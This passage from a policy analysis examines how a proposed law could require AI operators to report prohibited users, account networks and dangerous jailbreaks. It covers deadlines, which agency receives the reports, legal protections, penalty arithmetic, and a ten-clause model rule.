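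A less intrusive rule would have firms check account data before conversations. Software can find patterns like the shared payment methods in Anthropic's distillation case without a person reading anyone's chats, and staff would open only the accounts it flags. This would catch organised users much better than lone ones. A teenager planning a shooting has one payment card and ordinary hours of use, so finding him requires scanning what he writes.

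Open-weight developers can't run any of these checks, so a rule based on knowledge requires almost nothing of them and gives their products a small cost advantage. Part of this gap could be closed, because many people use open-weight models through companies that host them, and these hosts have accounts, payment details and logs like any other service. Moran's bill would not cover these hosts, because it binds only those who develop, train or substantially modify a model. It also would not cover a cloud company that only resells someone else's closed model, although resellers in Anthropic's case had used accounts on cloud platforms too.

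*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests requiring reports from developers and encouraging voluntary ones from businesses further down the supply chain. That division suits flaws in a model, but the duty to report prohibited users should fall on whoever controls the account. Nobody can report an army that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, and the rule's drafters should acknowledge this.

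### Who gets the report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, from aviation to pesticides. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to learn from accidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both aims may need two systems.

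Moran's bill includes a reporting rule and puts the Commerce Department in charge of it. Commerce also runs export controls, which officials used against Fable 5, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has more leads than its staff can follow. The choice makes some sense for reports about prohibited users, because BIS keeps the Entity List and could check a report against its own files. But a developer deciding whether a jailbreak is serious enough to report would be reporting to the department best able to take its product off the market.

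*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours reporting to an independent outside body. It proposes combining compulsory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, and having an independent agency investigate. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary in the Commerce Department to receive reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, finds that this official would not be confirmed by the Senate and would have no budget or power to demand documents.

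The same analysis contrasts this with aviation, where a confidential office collects reports and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes with subpoena power. It also describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government modeled on the aviation board and set up in 2022 without passing a law. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of American telecoms companies. A developer deciding whether to rely on a promise of confidentiality should consider whether the office making it will still exist in three years.

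Aviation also shows that honest reporting can become normal. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration, compared with the 20% of Hive's victims who told the police. It probably helps that pilots are rarely blamed for these collisions. The California report similarly expects reporting to work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or where the law protects the reporter. AI misuse includes some cases that developers would rather not report. Anthropic willingly publicized Chinese companies copying its model, but no developer wants to volunteer that its staff discussed a future killer's account and did nothing. Voluntary channels may be enough for the first kind of case, but the second needs a duty to report.

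Collecting reports from more than one source also helps. At least ten reporting systems besides the main one contributed to the FAA's wildlife data. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. For AI misuse, the additional sources would be cloud companies, banks, researchers and rival developers.

Reports from rivals are awkward to handle because a developer gains customers when a competitor's model goes offline. Moran's bill invites such reports, perhaps by accident. It requires a covered developer to report activity related to "a covered model", which isn't limited to the developer's own models. Read literally, the bill would give a developer seven days to report a dangerous jailbreak it found in a competitor's model. It would keep the report out of court proceedings against the developer that filed it, but not out of proceedings against the competitor.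 Each developer would then have a reason to report first, as members of a cartel do, and some of the reports would be true and useful. To discourage the rest, the agency should tell the accused developer immediately, hear its answer before acting unless lives are at stake, and give it the same protection as the company that reported it.

Information sharing through the Frontier Model Forum creates a related difficulty. Its members agree to use what they learn from each other only for listed safety and security purposes. But if a tip from another member counts as knowledge, receiving one could start the seven-day clock, and members would have reason to share less. The Forum wants sharing kept separate from reporting duties. A rule could do that by leaving the duty with the company whose service the user was on. Another company that received the tip would have to report only if it found the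 same user among its own customers.

### How fast

The seven-day limit in Moran's bill is in the middle of the range. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, as New York's law does, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California allows up to 15 days. Moran's bill would let Commerce shorten the limit and require it to do so when serious harm is imminent or continuing. Developers could report before they had all the facts and add the rest later.

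The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce hasty and unreliable reports when they assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. Arnold and Llerena would let companies file most reports on a regular schedule. When speed matters but a long form would get in the way of the response, they would require a brief notice first and a full account after the company had dealt with the problem.

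The best deadline for reporting prohibited users depends on what the report is for. Police who might stop an attack need it within hours. A network of 20,000 accounts replaces the ones it loses, so reporting it within an hour of discovery wouldn't be enough to catch it. Investigators of such a network need a careful list of payment methods and addresses, and a week is enough time to prepare one. They may also want some accounts left open while they trace the owner, so the rule should let them ask for this and protect a developer that agrees.

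### What officials may do with a report

Moran's bill would give strong protection to developers that report. Nobody could use a report, or material written solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The public couldn't obtain the report through a records request. If Commerce shared the report with another agency, including the police or an intelligence service, the same limits would apply to that agency.

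The bill has three exceptions. Commerce can use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. Anyone can still hold the developer liable using information obtained independently. Any agency can use the report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.

The last exception seems reasonable, since a government could hardly ignore a dangerous flaw it had learned of. But it also seems broad enough to cover a repeat of the Fable 5 directive, which officials justified on national-security grounds. The bill would therefore protect a developer from fines and lawsuits, which it had little reason to expect in most misuse cases, but not from a shutdown, which it now has most reason to fear.

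The FRONTIER Act has a better answer to that fear. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that under the bill the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only after finding in writing that a catastrophic risk was imminent. An order would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the government would have to prove its case at an expedited hearing. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict an advanced model because of catastrophic risk. A drafter could combine the limits on evidence in Moran's bill with the FRONTIER Act's limits on shutdowns.

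Protecting a developer's report from use in lawsuits would still leave victims other evidence of negligence. Suppose a developer's staff flag a user three times, managers do nothing, and the user then poisons someone. The victim's family couldn't use the report, but they could still demand the flags, the managers' messages and the user's conversations, because all of those existed before the report. The protection does hide negligence if nobody outside the company knows that the poisoner used the model, because then the family doesn't know whom to sue. But without the protection, the developer might not have reported at all, and the family still wouldn't know.

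The drafter can narrow this gap by requiring developers to tell identifiable victims, as state data breach laws do, and by withdrawing the protection from a company that reports late or lies. Moran's bill includes neither condition. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests publishing part of the data, or regular summaries of trends, so that confidential reports still lead to some public accountability.

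Researchers mostly favour some protection for companies that report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses. GovAI recommends only pilots of safe harbours (rules that shield a company that meets set conditions). A pilot seems right, because nobody has measured whether such promises increase reporting. The best example of such protection is in aviation, where staff who promptly report their own near misses almost always escape discipline. But it protects individuals from their employer or regulator, not companies from their customers.

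None of this protects users. Moran's bill doesn't limit how much personal information a report may contain or how long the government may keep it, and it doesn't require anyone to tell innocent users that they were reported. That may be tolerable if only a dangerous model triggers a report, but a rule aimed at users needs stronger protections. One option is for reports to name organisations, but to name individuals only when someone's life is in danger. Otherwise, the police would need a court order to learn who they are.

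### Making silence expensive

If a report costs a firm $1 million and the authorities discover one in five unreported cases, the expected penalty for not reporting is a fifth of the legal penalty. The legal penalty must therefore exceed $5 million for reporting to be cheaper.

| Cost of reporting | Penalty needed if 1 in 20 silences comes to light | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
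| $1 million | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| $11 million | $220 million | $55 million | $22 million |

Moran's bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million for each violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. In the central case, the penalty must exceed $5 million, which takes three days at the maximum. With the seven-day deadline, a developer that stays silent would pass that threshold on the tenth day after learning of the event. If a developer that gets caught also has to spend the $1 million, the penalty need only exceed $4 million, which still takes three days.

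These are maximums, and Commerce would have to consider how culpable the developer was, its past record and any good-faith effort to comply. If it typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the developer would have to stay silent for more than 25 days. But hidden events tend to stay hidden much longer, and the maximum for one hidden for a year would be over $700 million. The size of the penalty isn't the bill's weak point, though a developer may doubt that Commerce would ever impose so much for one missing report.

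The bottom row of the table adds the fear of a shutdown. A 2% chance of a $500 million shutdown has an expected cost of $10 million, as the previous section showed, and the report itself costs another $1 million. The penalty for silence would then have to exceed $55 million, or 28 days at the maximum rate. Limiting the government's power to shut models down would therefore do as much for reporting as multiplying the penalty by eleven. Simple forms and clear definitions would also help by making reports cheaper. Cutting the cost of a report from $1 million to $100,000 reduces the necessary penalty tenfold.

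Better detection also reduces the penalty needed. Moran's bill would let Commerce inspect records, issue subpoenas and question people under oath, none of which the FRONTIER Act allows. Neither bill protects employees who speak up, and the FRONTIER Act dropped protections that were in an earlier draft. This is a serious omission because employees could make detection much more likely. About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. If the authorities had a one-in-five chance of finding out on their own, and each of twelve employees had an independent 10% chance of telling them, the detection probability would be 77%. A penalty of $1.3 million would then be enough, which is less than the bill's maximum penalty for one day.

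A government could also pay developers for reports, which worked in the laboratory cartel experiments. Payment is less open to abuse here than with exporters, but it would reward developers for reporting every suspicious account they could find. It would be safer for the government to cover only the documented cost of reports that officials had requested.

### What the developer gets back

Reporting usually goes one way, and the Frontier Model Forum defines it that way, in contrast to sharing, in which everyone both gives and receives information. Moran's bill fits that definition because Commerce would not have to reply to the developer, though it would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about urgent reports within 48 hours.

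*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting information doesn't reduce risk by itself. With reports of prohibited users, the useful next step would be to compare them across companies. One developer might see 300 suspicious accounts and another might see 400 that used the same payment cards, but neither could tell from its own records that the accounts belonged to one network. Anthropic had this kind of help in the distillation case, but it depended on goodwill between competitors. An agency that received both reports could match the accounts, warn both companies, and warn others without naming the source.

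Feedback would also give honest developers a reason to send good reports. If OpenAI refers 100 users it suspects may be violent and never learns which referrals mattered, it can't improve its threshold for reporting. The police could tell it, for example, that three were dangerous and 97 were not. They would have to avoid revealing details of an investigation, but in many cases they would only need to say whether the report was useful.

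There is little evidence that feedback increases reporting. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its first year of information sharing led to concrete improvements in members' safety and security, but it gives no figures. A promise of help also has to be public to persuade anyone to report, whereas the FBI kept secret that it had decryption keys for Hive's victims.

### A model rule

The rule below is written for a national legislature. "Strong" means several studies or simple arithmetic support the clause, and "weak" means it rests on a single case, an analogy or reasoning alone.

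1. The duty falls on any operator, meaning a company that controls the accounts through which people use an advanced AI model, whether it built the model or only hosts it. *Weak.* The main support is Anthropic's account of resellers that worked through cloud platforms.
2. An operator must report a user that is on a government list, works for a foreign military or intelligence service, or runs a network of accounts that hides its owner. It must also report a jailbreak that reliably unlocks help with serious attacks, and any credible plan to kill or injure people. The duty applies even if the operator stopped the user. *Weak.* Known cases show what narrower triggers miss, but no government has tried this list.
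3. An operator must compare accounts for signs of common control and keep records for 30 days. Staff read conversations only after software flags them. *Weak.* Theory and a few environmental cases explain why a rule needs minimum checks. Nobody has measured which checks work or how many users they would drive away.
4. An independent inspectorate checks a random sample of operators' records every year, and the law protects employees who report to it. *Strong* for the inspections, because most of the research on American polluters finds that facilities disclose more after an inspection. The support for protecting employees is weaker.
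5. The operator tells the police within 24 hours if lives are in danger. It sends a short notice of anything else within seven days and a full account within 60. *Weak.* Many laws use limits like these, but no study compares them.
6. Reports other than urgent ones go to an office that Congress creates by law and that can't fine operators or restrict models. *Weak.* Wei and Heim found that this separation is common practice, which isn't proof that it works.
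7. Nobody may use a timely and truthful report against the operator, but records that already existed remain available to courts. Officials may restrict a model only after a written finding of imminent danger and a prompt hearing. *Weak.* Nobody has measured the effect of such protection on reporting.
8. Reports name individuals only when lives are in danger. In other cases the police need a court order for the name, and the office deletes personal data that it no longer needs. *Weak.* This clause reflects a judgement about privacy more than a finding.
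9. The daily penalty for silence is high enough that the total exceeds the cost of reporting divided by the chance of discovery. *Strong* on the need for a penalty, since silence is otherwise always cheaper for a developer that has broken no law. The right amount depends on a probability that nobody knows.
10. The office tells the operator within 30 days whether its report was useful, and warns other operators about the same user. *Weak.* The industry's own sharing scheme is the only direct precedent, and its results are private.
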